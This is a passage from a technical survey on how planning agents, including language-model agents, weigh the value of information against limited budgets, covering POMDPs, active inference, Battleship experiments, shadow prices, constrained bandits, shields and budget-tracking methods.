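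Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, had GPT-4o play the game 40 times under each of several conditions. The model had already heard one sound before its first turn. When its prompt contained only the latest sound, it never listened again, opened the right door 80% of the time and scored −12 on average. Asking it to keep a written summary of its belief made no difference. When software calculated the exact probabilities and put them in the prompt, the model listened 1.45 times on average, opened the right door 95% of the time and scored 3.1 on average.

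The model's behavior clearly changed, but the effect on payoff is less certain because a single tiger outweighs ten prizes. In another 25 games with the exact probabilities, the success rate was 84% and the average payoff was −9.2. The experiment also required no planning. The prompt's instruction was to maximise expected *immediate* reward, which favors listening (−1) over opening (−6.5) at 85% certainty and favors opening at 97%. A model that followed this instruction exactly would therefore open at a lead of two without considering how another sound could affect its later decisions. GPT-4o is also an old model.

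### Why exact planning is hard

A plan for several steps must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With three actions and two possible sounds, the tiger problem has 27 different plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most plans are not the best choice at any belief, so a solver can discard them. In the repeated game, only five of the 27 two-step plans are worth keeping. But the number worth keeping can itself grow exponentially with the number of steps.

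A general shortcut around this difficulty is unlikely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning is *PSPACE-complete* when the agent sees the state only partially, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. If the agent can see the full state, planning takes only polynomial time.

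Problems with no fixed end are harder still. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. This matters less when future rewards are discounted, because rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the total. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a planner can then approximate the true value as closely as needed by planning for a long but finite time. Without a discount, even approximating the value is undecidable.

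These are worst-case results, and practical planners avoid them by approximating. *Point-based* methods calculate values only for a sample of the beliefs the agent could plausibly reach. POMCP draws a possible state from the belief and simulates a series of actions and observations from there. It repeats this thousands of times, simulating actions more often if they have done well so far, and then chooses the opening action with the best average result. It does not need to list every state, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on the quality of its simulator and the number of runs.

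Some planning shortcuts ignore the value of information. QMDP, for example, solves the problem as if each possible state were known, then averages the results over the agent's belief. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains that this is too optimistic because it assumes the agent will see the true state after its next action. An agent that expects this has no reason to spend resources on an observation.

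QMDP happens to do well in the single tiger game. Its calculation treats the tiger's location as known after one action, so it gives listening a value of 9, and the agent listens until it is over 99% sure where the tiger is. If we add a third action, waiting, which has a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing, the same calculation gives waiting a value of 9.5, and the agent waits forever.

An *open-loop* planner makes the opposite mistake. It chooses a fixed sequence of actions in advance, as if it could never react to what it observes. Since nothing it hears can change its later actions, it treats listening as a pure loss. Wei proves that a planner that accounts for its later reactions never has a lower expected value, and that its advantage can be large only when the observations carry a lot of information.

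### Rewarding information directly

If looking far ahead is too expensive, a designer can instead add a reward for information. *Active inference*, a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience, builds such a reward into the agent's objective. In the report's notation, the agent chooses actions that give a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\log \tilde P(o)\big]+\mathrm{IG}(b,a).$$

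$\tilde P$ is a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. The first term is therefore an expected reward, where each outcome's reward is the logarithm of its probability under $\tilde P$. The second is the information gain about the hidden state. Researchers in the field usually negate the whole expression, call it *expected free energy*, and say that the agent minimises it. *Scaling active inference* (2019) calls the two terms extrinsic and intrinsic value.

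The formula's defenders see an advantage in measuring reward and information in the same units. An unsure agent has a lot to gain from exploring. As it learns, the information term shrinks and the reward term matters more, so exploration fades without a separate schedule. Wei cites several experiments in which the information term led agents to explore more of their environment and often to do better at the task.

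Wei also defends the information term more precisely. The standard version of active inference is an open-loop planner, meaning it ignores that later actions can depend on what the agent observes. Without the information term, the agent would have no reason to listen for the tiger. Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, adding the term lowers the upper bound on how far the agent falls short of optimal play. This doesn't prove that the agent does better, because the true shortfall may be well below the bound in either case. One of the assumptions is also very strong. It requires each action to yield at least 2 nats of information (about 2.9 bits), while the tiger's location is only 1 bit in total.

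The main objection is that the agent is rewarded for useless information. Suppose the agent in front of the two doors can also look out of a window to see whether it is raining, for a penalty of 0.2. If the chance of rain is 50%, looking gives a full bit of information, while the first sound gives only 0.39 bits about the tiger. Looking out of the window therefore ranks first by information gain, although the weather has nothing to do with the doors. If each bit earns a reward of 1, the agent will look, and it may keep looking if the weather keeps changing.

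Wei gives a mathematical version of this concern. With ordinary rewards, value is a convex function of the agent's belief, so being more certain helps on average. The information term is concave, because an uncertain agent has more left to learn and can earn more reward by learning it. Wei warns that the agent may become "distracted" from its task.

A designer can reduce the problem by making rewards large compared with information. Multiplying the rewards by $\lambda$ is equivalent to multiplying the information term by $1/\lambda$. So even with common units, someone still has to choose how much reward a bit is worth, and the right value depends on the task. A value below 0.2 is safe in the window example, but it might be too low for an open-loop planner that would not listen without the bonus.

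A newer version, *sophisticated* active inference, does plan for what the agent will observe later. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) compares the two versions in the limit where rewards outweigh everything else. In that limit, the standard version maximises reward only one step ahead, while the sophisticated version does so over any finite number of steps. This supports the sophisticated version as a planner, but the result relies on making the information term negligible. Wei notes that when the term is not negligible, it is added to a calculation that already includes the value of later observations.

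An information reward still suits a robot whose task is to map an area. It can also be a reasonable shortcut when planning ahead is too slow and most of what the agent could learn is relevant to its task. As a compromise, the agent can use information gain to choose which question to ask, then use the expected effect on the task to decide whether to ask it. Yang and colleagues used a similar compromise for messages between models.

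### Collaborative Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested this compromise with a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. Four ships of two to five tiles are hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, a Captain either shoots at a tile or asks a question, and a Spotter who sees the whole board answers yes or no. The Captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and language models then played as Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

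There are about a billion possible boards, too many to run every candidate question on each of them. The software therefore draws a sample of boards that fit what the Captain can see, and gives more weight to those that fit the answers so far. The language model proposes up to ten questions, and the software turns each one into a short program that it can run on every sampled board. If a weighted share $p$ of the boards gives the answer "yes", and the Spotter is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the information gain is

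$$\mathrm{IG}=H_2\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_2(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_2(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. Grand and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1. A question that splits the boards in half then yields 0.53 bits, and one to which only a tenth of the boards answer "yes" yields 0.21.

The software takes the question with the highest information gain and decides whether to ask it by looking one step ahead. It asks if

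$$0.95\,\sum_{o}\Pr(o)\,\max_u \Pr(\text{hit at }u\mid o)\;>\;\max_u \Pr(\text{hit at }u),$$

where $o$ is the answer and $u$ is a tile. Suppose the best shot now has a 30% chance of hitting, and a question would raise that to 50% after "yes" and lower it to 25% after "no", with both answers equally likely. The average is 37.5%, or 35.6% after the discount, so the Captain asks. (The formula in the paper averages over the answers before it chooses a tile. Read literally, it would never favor a question, because the average for any fixed tile equals its present chance. The program presumably chose the best tile after each answer, since it asked nearly every question it could.)

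The main score, F1, combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles the Captain found, and a perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | F1 | Questions per game | Information per question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| Software that only shoots | 0.614 | 0 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| with chosen questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.47 |
| with chosen shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
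| with both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| with both and the lookahead rule | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o with all three | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.47 |

With all three methods, Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak model, beat the human players in 82% of comparisons, up from 8% without them. It beat GPT-5 in 67%, up from 0%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, about 1% of the $144 for GPT-5. Each comparison is between two separate games on the same board, and the Captain that sank every ship in fewer shots wins.

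Most of the improvement came from better shooting. Better questions nearly doubled the information Llama-4-Scout got from each one, but alone they raised the score by only 0.026, because the model made poor use of the answers. When the software chose the shots, the score rose by 0.318. Software that always shoots at the most likely tile and never asks a question did as well as the human players with their eight questions.

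The shooting software needed 28.8 shots per game without questions. Llama-4-Scout with all three methods needed 21.0, using the same rule for choosing shots. Fifteen well-chosen questions therefore saved roughly eight shots, or about half a shot per question.

The game limits the number of questions but doesn't charge for them. Human players earned $0.20 for each hit and lost $0.10 for each miss, whatever they asked, and the models' scores depended only on their shots. If each question had cost 10 cents, asking all fifteen would have cost $1.50 and avoided misses worth about $0.80. Since questions were free, a Captain had no reason to leave any unused, and the full method used almost all of them. People and GPT-5 stopped at about eight, although each question did take people time and effort.

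The lookahead rule therefore mainly changed when the models asked their questions. Without it, Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start, before any shots had shown which ones would be useful. The rule spread them through the game, which is closer to how people and GPT-5 played. It added only 0.023 to Llama-4-Scout's score and 0.029 to GPT-4o's, and part of that may have come from asking more questions, since GPT-4o went from 11.6 per game to 15. The rule also doesn't account for how many questions remain, so it can't save one for when it would help more.

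Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, in which the player identifies one of 100 characters with eight yes-or-no questions and a single guess. The same methods for choosing questions and guesses raised the success rate of Llama-4-Scout from 30% to 72% and that of GPT-4o from 62% to 90%. They left out the decision of when to ask, because asking carries no penalty in this game and a player should therefore use all eight questions.

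Both games have known rules, so a programmer can write code that generates possible boards or lists the characters. An agent that debugs software or searches the web has no such generator, and Grand and colleagues suggest it might have to learn one.

### Testing the environment before planning

Sometimes the agent doesn't even know what its own actions do. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) presents InfoSeeker, a system for such cases. It prompts a language model to run small diagnostic trials and summarise what they reveal before writing or revising its plan. In one task, a robot arm has a fault that shifts every movement by the same amount. InfoSeeker sends the arm to a few target positions, compares those targets with where the arm ends up, and corrects for the difference.

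With Gemini Flash 2.0, this raised the success rate on the faulty arm to 80%, compared with 6% for the best other method. The paper's abstract highlights this 74-point gain, but it comes from a single task and model. With GPT-4o, the success rates in the same comparison were 22% and 12%.

InfoSeeker prompts the model to gather information before acting, but doesn't estimate what a trial is worth. Each trial uses some of the 100 steps allowed per task. The trials helped most when they could expose a fault that would ruin every later action. With reversed steering controls, for example, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 44%. The trials helped less when the missing fact was simple and the plan was difficult. In a task with several stacks of blocks, the agent only had to check its inventory before rearranging the blocks, and InfoSeeker with GPT-4o succeeded 26% of the time, against 50% for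 a method that wrote a new plan after each failure.

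## How a shrinking budget changes what information is worth

InfoSeeker can use any of its 100 steps for a diagnostic trial, but that leaves one step fewer for the task. Most of the calculations so far have treated this kind of loss as a fixed amount, such as 0.5 for each survey. With a limited stock, however, the loss from using a unit depends on how many units are left and what the agent could still do with them.

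### The rover's battery

Suppose the rover runs on a battery. Drilling takes 4 units of energy and the survey takes 1, and the rover can do the survey only once. Water is still worth 10, and energy left at the end is worth nothing. After drilling a dry hole, the rover can drill at the other site if it has enough energy. The probability that the water is at site A starts at 0.6, and the survey is 80% reliable. With these numbers, the survey was worth 2 when energy was unlimited and the rover could drill only once.

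With 4 units, the rover can drill once, for an expected payoff of 6. If it surveys first, it has 3 units left and can't drill, so its expected payoff falls to 0. With 5, 6 or 7 units, it can still drill only once, but it has a spare unit for the survey, which raises its expected payoff from 6 to 8.

With 8 units, the rover can drill at both sites if necessary, so it is certain to find water. A survey would leave it with 7 units, enough to drill only once, and its expected payoff would fall from 10 to 8. With 9 or more units, it can survey and still drill at both sites, so its payoff is 10 whether or not it surveys.

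No fixed fee for surveying reproduces these answers. If the fee were below 2, the rover would survey with 4 units left and strand itself, and it would survey with 8 units left and give up a guaranteed success. If the fee were above 2, it would never survey, and it would waste the spare unit it has at 5 to 7 units.

As the rover's battery falls from 9 units to 4, the survey goes from harmless to harmful, then useful, and finally disastrous. The rover therefore shouldn't simply explore while it has plenty of energy and become more cautious as its supply runs down. The amount of energy matters only because it determines whether the unit the survey consumes has a better use.

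### The shadow price

To express this as a rule, we can make the remaining budget part of the state, as Lamb and colleagues do. Let $V(b,B)$ be the highest expected payoff for an agent that has belief $b$ and $B$ units left and does without the observation. If the observation uses $\kappa$ units, the agent should take it when

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,V(b_o,B-\kappa)\;>\;V(b,B).$$

Subtracting $V(b,B-\kappa)$ from both sides gives

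$$\underbrace{\sum_o \Pr(o)\,V(b_o,B-\kappa)-V(b,B-\kappa)}_{\text{value of the information}}\;>\;\underbrace{V(b,B)-V(b,B-\kappa)}_{\text{value of the units}}.$$

The left-hand side is the value of information as before, but for an agent that has only $B-\kappa$ units left to act with. The right-hand side is what the units would have added to the payoff if the agent had kept them. For a single unit, this is the *shadow price*,

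$$\lambda(b,B)=V(b,B)-V(b,B-1).$$

An agent should therefore look only if the value of the information exceeds the number of units it uses times their shadow price. (If the price changes from one unit to the next, the agent adds up the separate prices.) For the rover, the two sides come out as follows:

| Energy left | Value of the information | Shadow price of the unit | Gain from surveying |
|---|---|---|---|
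| 4 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 5 to 7 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of the survey depends on the rover's energy budget. Its result is worthless at 4 units, because the rover would have no energy left to act on it, and also at 9, because the rover has enough energy to try both sites anyway.

The last row depends on leftover energy having no use. If the rover needed it for another job, a survey could save more energy than it used by avoiding a wasted drilling. At a starting belief of 0.6, the survey lowers the chance of a second drilling from 0.4 to 0.2, which saves 0.8 units on average, but the survey uses 1. At 0.5, it saves 1.2 units on average, a net gain of 0.2. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, saved energy is also useful because actions fail more often when energy is low.

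The rover's shadow price changes abruptly because the rover has one job and drilling takes a large block of energy. When many small purchases share a budget, the shadow price is much steadier. The model in the first section has $10,000 for 500 questions. At $100 per search, it can make 100 searches and should use them on the questions where a search would most raise its chance of a correct answer. If the smallest of these 100 gains is 0.3, another $100 would add about 0.3 correct answers, so the shadow price is 0.003 correct answers per dollar. The model can then use 0.3 as a fixed threshold for searching throughout the run. At $20 per search, it can afford to search on every question, so the shadow price is zero and any gain justifies a search.

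A fixed fee is therefore a good approximation when each purchase is a tiny part of the budget. But to find the right fee, the agent has to know roughly what questions are still to come.

### Budgets that hold only on average

The most common formal model of planning with a budget is the *constrained POMDP*, which adds a second quantity, such as energy use or damage, to an ordinary POMDP. The agent chooses the plan $\pi$ that maximises its expected total reward $V_R(\pi)$ while keeping the expected total of the second quantity, $V_C(\pi)$, below a limit $B$.

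Planners usually turn the limit into a penalty by choosing a multiplier $\lambda$ and solving an ordinary POMDP in which each action's reward is $R-\lambda C$. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how to reduce the constrained problem to a sequence of ordinary ones that any existing solver can handle. The learning method in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) raises the multiplier when the current plan exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

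The final multiplier is the shadow price of the average budget. Suppose a plan $\pi^*$ is the best one at price $\lambda$ and uses exactly $B$ on average. Then every other plan $\pi$ satisfies

$$V_R(\pi)-V_R(\pi^*)\;\le\;\lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi)-B\big).$$

A plan that uses one more unit on average can therefore gain at most $\lambda$.

A limit on average use is looser than a limit on each run. Suppose the rover may use at most 4 units on average. Drilling at A, and then at B if A is dry, always finds water and uses 5.6 units on average. If the rover follows that plan with probability 5/7 and stays parked otherwise, it uses 4 units on average and has an expected value of 7.14, compared with 6 for a rover that has only 4 units. But a 4-unit battery can't supply the 8 units that the plan sometimes needs. The average limit suits a monthly bill or a fleet that shares its fuel, where one run can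 use what another saved.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows how a limit on expected damage can lead an agent to ignore a warning. In its example, a rover can take tunnel A, which has the higher reward but may be rocky, or tunnel B, which is clear. Rocks do 10 units of wheel damage, and expected damage must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and the rover gets a reading that is right 80% of the time. Expected damage in tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The average is 5, so the best plan under the constraint is to take tunnel A whatever the reading is.

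In half the runs, this rover drives into a tunnel where it expects 8 units of damage, although it could take the clear one. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The reading is worthless to the rover because it never changes the choice of tunnel. If the rover plans again after a "rocky" reading, with the same limit of 5 from that point on, it switches to tunnel B. In Ho and colleagues' simplified version of the problem, a rover that switches like this earns less than one that chose tunnel B from the start.

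The remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history. The remaining allowance starts at the limit and falls by the expected damage from each action, and the rest of the plan must fit within what is left. If future damage is discounted, the allowance is also rescaled at each step. The agent can then no longer use a lucky reading in one run to justify excess damage in another. Actual damage can still exceed the limit, because the agent doesn't know the true state and the constraint covers only expected damage.

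An agent on a budget can also keep collecting information but do it differently. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) includes a problem in which a robot has to reach a lit region to find out where it is. The best first move is a jump of 10 without a constraint, but only 5 with one, so that the robot doesn't overshoot and break the limit. One version of the planner favored even smaller steps. It overestimated how much later moves would count against the limit because it didn't account for the robot's ability to recover from an early move.

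### Learning while the stock runs down

So far the agent has known how likely each outcome is and how much of its budget each action uses. In *bandits with knapsacks*, it has to learn both. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) extends the multi-armed bandit so that each pull gives a reward and uses up some amount of one or more resources. Play stops when any resource, including time, runs out.

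One example is a shop with a limited number of identical items and a queue of customers. The shop offers each customer a price and sees only whether they buy. To find out how many people would pay a low price, it has to offer that price, and each sale uses an item that a later customer might have bought for more. In an ordinary bandit problem, a bad experiment loses reward only in that round, but here it also reduces what the shop can earn later. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) warns that when the environment can change, exploration may also use so much of the budget that it severely limits later exploitation.

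Another difficulty is that the best strategy may be a mixture of machines. Suppose each pull of one machine uses a unit of fuel, each pull of another uses a unit of water, and every pull earns 1. A player with 100 units of both earns 100 from either machine alone and 200 by alternating. So the player has to learn which combination uses the supplies best, and comparing the machines one by one won't reveal it.

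One of the two algorithms that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose keeps an estimated shadow price for each resource and adjusts it after every round according to how much has been used. It then makes optimistic estimates of each arm's reward and resource use, and pulls the arm with the highest ratio of estimated reward to resource use, weighted by the shadow prices. The optimistic estimates lead the algorithm to try arms it has little data on, while the prices make it less likely to try arms that use a scarce resource.

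With $m$ arms, a smallest budget of $B$ and a best achievable total reward of $\mathrm{OPT}$, the expected loss compared with the best strategy is at most about

$$\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{OPT}}+\mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{m/B},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the effect of the limited stock. With 10 arms and a budget of 1,000, it is 10% of the best total. With a budget of 100, it is 32%, and with a budget of 10 the guarantee is empty. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. An agent with few units per option can't learn the right prices by experiment, so it has to rely on what it knew beforehand.

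### When running out ends the game

In the knapsack model, supplies only fall. An investor or a foraging animal can also build them up, as long as they don't run out first. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a player who starts with a budget $B$, adds each reward to it (rewards can be negative), and has to stop for good if the budget reaches zero.

Suppose each pull adds 1, removes 1 or leaves the budget unchanged. The arm with the highest average reward may then be different from the safest one. Arm X adds 1 with probability 0.6 and removes 1 with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 0.2. Arm Y adds 1 with probability 0.10 and removes 1 with probability 0.02, for an average gain of only 0.08. The chance that a player who always pulls the same arm is eventually ruined is

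$$\left(\frac{\Pr(-1)}{\Pr(+1)}\right)^{B}.$$

A player who starts with 3 units has a 30% chance of running out of budget with arm X and a 0.8% chance with arm Y. Over 1,000 rounds, always pulling X gains about 142 on average, and always pulling Y gains about 79. A player who pulls Y until the budget reaches 10 and then switches to X gains about 185.

This player knows the odds. A player who has to learn them can't risk many experiments at the start, when a short run of losses would end the game. Riou and colleagues conclude that a good policy first sticks with whichever arm seems safe, explores once it has built up a reserve, and then exploits what it has found. An ordinary bandit player explores at the beginning instead. They also point out that once the budget exceeds the number of rounds left, ruin is impossible and the player can explore as if there were no constraint. A player who doesn't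 know when the game ends can't tell when it has reached that point, so it has to stay cautious.

The guarantees are weaker than for an ordinary bandit. For any policy, there is some set of arms on which another policy earns more, by an amount proportional to the length of the game. Riou and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat on some sets of arms without doing worse on others. They find one for rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but it is one reasonable compromise among several. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) lets the designer choose the compromise by setting how heavily the objective penalizes ruin, beyond the reward lost through ruin.

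### Forbidding actions that risk exhaustion

If running out of a resource is unacceptable, a designer can make it impossible instead of penalizing it. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023) do this in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* with a *shield*, a program that removes dangerous actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Their agents run on a battery that can be recharged only in certain places.

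For each situation, the program calculates the minimum battery level from which the agent can still be certain of reaching its goal without running out. It allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves the battery at or above the minimum for the new situation. To do this, it needs to know which states are possible, but not how probable they are.

The rover needs at least 8 units to be certain of finding water. The shield would forbid the survey with 8 units and allow it with 9, which agrees with the table above. With 4 to 7 units, no plan guarantees success, so no action is safe by the shield's standard, although the rover could still have a 60% chance of finding water with 4 units and an 80% chance with 5 to 7.

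Ajdarów and colleagues added the shield to POMCP, the planner that simulates possible futures, and compared the combination with POMCP alone. When POMCP alone exhausted the battery, they counted the run as never reaching the goal.

| Problem | Never ran out: with shield / without | Reached the goal: with shield / without |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, sounds 85% reliable | 100% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.4% |
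| Tiger, sounds 60% reliable | 100% / 86.8% | 57.3% / 48.5% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% |

In this version of the tiger problem, listening drains the battery and the tiger may move during a recharge, so recharging may make what the agent has learned out of date. When the sounds are reliable, the agent needs to listen so few times that the shield makes almost no difference. When they are unreliable, the unshielded agent ran out of energy in 13% of its 1,000 runs. Opening a door is enough to count as reaching the goal, and the shielded agent's average loss was slightly higher, though the results varied too much to say which agent did better.

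In the Manhattan example, a fast route carries a small risk of exhaustion, which the shield rules out. Without the shield, POMCP took that risk and arrived within the time limit more often. That may be the better choice for a delivery company, but not for an ambulance. The shield also needs a complete model of the environment, and the time to compute it can grow exponentially with the number of states.

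A cruder precaution is to set aside a reserve. *Energy-Constrained Active Exploration Under Incremental-Resolution Symbolic Perception* (Kamale, Haesaert and Vasile, 2023) does this for a rescue robot that doesn't know how many fires or victims it will find. Before the robot starts, its program divides the battery's energy between moving around and dealing with what it finds, so exploration can't use up the energy for rescue. But the split is a guess, and a robot that finds more victims than expected may have to leave some without help while it still has energy for movement.

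### Whether models can tell what they will need

To apply any of these rules, an agent has to know how much the rest of its task will use. If a rover has 4 units and wrongly estimates that drilling takes 3, it will treat one unit as spare, set the shadow price at zero, do the survey and strand itself.

Lin and colleagues tested this kind of estimate in BAGEN. They let each model complete its tasks with no budget limit and recorded every step. They then replayed each record up to a given turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to say that the task had become impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, question answering by search, repairs to real software and the warehouse simulation. The models, which were current in spring 2026, were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3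 235B.

When the ranges missed the true amount, they were more often too low than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. Gemini had the best result, with ranges that contained the true amount 50% of the time in the warehouse task. Most results were below 40%. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. Success at a task correlated only weakly with accurate estimates, at about 0.35. On the search questions, for example, Opus answered the most questions correctly, but Sonnet's ranges were more accurate.

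The models also detected failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had ended each run at the model's first declaration that the task was impossible:

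| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% of checks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings seem large for models that recognize failure so late. A likely reason is that the rule acts on a single warning, even if the model would have become optimistic again on the next turn. Savings were largest in the warehouse and software tasks and almost zero on the search questions, where most runs ended after a few turns.

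BAGEN prompts the model for an estimate at every turn, but the model that did the task never sees the answer, so the results don't show that an agent would make such estimates unprompted or act on them. The search agents that kept using a broken tool suggest it might not. A simple program can also make some of these estimates. In the warehouse task, assuming that spending would continue at its average weekly rate so far often predicted the final bill as well as the models did, although the models were usually better at predicting storage space.

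Training improved feasibility judgements more than estimates of amounts. On the box puzzles, supervised training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's feasibility judgements from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to only 47% after both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their score when tested on another, so most of what they learned was specific to the task.

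### Showing agents their remaining budget

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how much of its budget remains. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tests a Budget Tracker, which adds a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. The agents had separate budgets for searching the web and opening pages. The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

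Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 14 of the 100 searches available and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It often stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. The tracker raised its accuracy to 14.6%. It also raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points for two other models and on two other question sets.

The paper also reports that the tracker let the agent reach the same accuracy with a tenth of the tool calls allowed and 31% less money. With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, Gemini answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents each, compared with 12.6% at 9.9 cents with 100 calls and no tracker. But with 10 calls and no tracker, it answered 10.3% correctly and cost only 5.2 cents per question. The tracker made the agent use more of its allowance, which corrected a tendency to explore too little.

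Some of these differences may be chance. Raising the allowance from 30 to 100 without the tracker added only half a search per question, yet accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, a gain nearly as large as the tracker's. The tracker's note also includes an instruction to make the best use of resources, which may have mattered as much as the numbers.

A fuller system called BATS takes the remaining budget into account when it plans and when it checks an answer. It separates clues that can suggest candidates from clues that can only confirm one, because checking a guess too early can waste calls. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS compares it with each clue and decides whether to accept it, investigate further or try another approach.

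BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6% with the same allowance of 100 calls per tool. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its check reached 18.7%, and one with neither planning nor checking reached 14.6%. Nearly half of the total gain came from continuing to use the allowance after the system had an answer. Continuing is the right policy when unused calls have no value, as was the case here, but it would be wasteful if another task could use them.

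#### A search that narrows as the budget falls

*Spend Less, Reason Better* builds the budget into the search procedure itself. The agent keeps a tree of partly finished lines of investigation. After each step, the same language model scores how much progress the step made, and the program updates the value $V$ of that branch. It then picks a branch $i$ to extend with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}},$$

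where $r$ is the fraction of the budget left, in tool calls or tokens, whichever is lower.

Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the program picks the better one 67% of the time. With half the budget left, it does so 80% of the time, and with a quarter left, 94%. The program explores less as the budget runs down, without anyone having to set a schedule.

The baseline agent worked through each question several times, until its budget ran out, and took the most common answer. On four sets of questions that each require several searches, a 20-billion-parameter model with 5 tool calls per question averaged 33.8% with the tree search and 19.4% without it. Repeated attempts with 20 calls reached 33.4%. More repeated attempts improved a 30-billion-parameter model without a reasoning mode only from 28.9% to 29.3%, because it kept making the same mistakes. With the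 tree search, it reached 38.6% using 5 calls.

At 10 calls, the smaller model scored 26.8% with repeated attempts and 21.5% with a tree search that picked branches at random. Adding the progress scores raised the tree search's result to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. The budget rule helped, but it always favors strong branches more than the scores alone do, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a fixed preference of the same average strength would have done as well.

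The paper proves that a search with a large enough budget will, with high probability, collect enough evidence to give an answer. The proof assumes that some line of investigation makes progress at every step, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. It requires a far larger budget than those used in the tests. If the right branch needs three steps and always has at least a one-in-ten chance of being chosen next, the formula requires about 130 steps for 95% confidence that the search will collect enough evidence.

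The rover example shows a more basic limitation. The rule depends on the fraction of the budget left, so an agent that starts with 4 units explores as freely as one that starts with 400. The rule also always narrows the search as the budget falls, but the rover should skip the survey at 8 units and do it at 7. The rule is a sensible approximation for a search with many similar steps. When one essential action needs a large share of the budget, the agent also has to reserve enough for that action.

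### Simulations in which energy means survival

In two recent simulations, language-model agents stop operating when their energy reaches zero. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) places agents on a 30-by-30 grid where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. Agents see only the squares near them, so they have to move to find food. The prompt describes the rules but sets no goal.

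The agents made longer journeys than a random walk would, which is a sensible way to look for scattered food. Once food was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where it was, while GPT-4o kept roaming. The simulation doesn't show whether roaming was worth the energy, because nobody calculated what the agents could expect to find.

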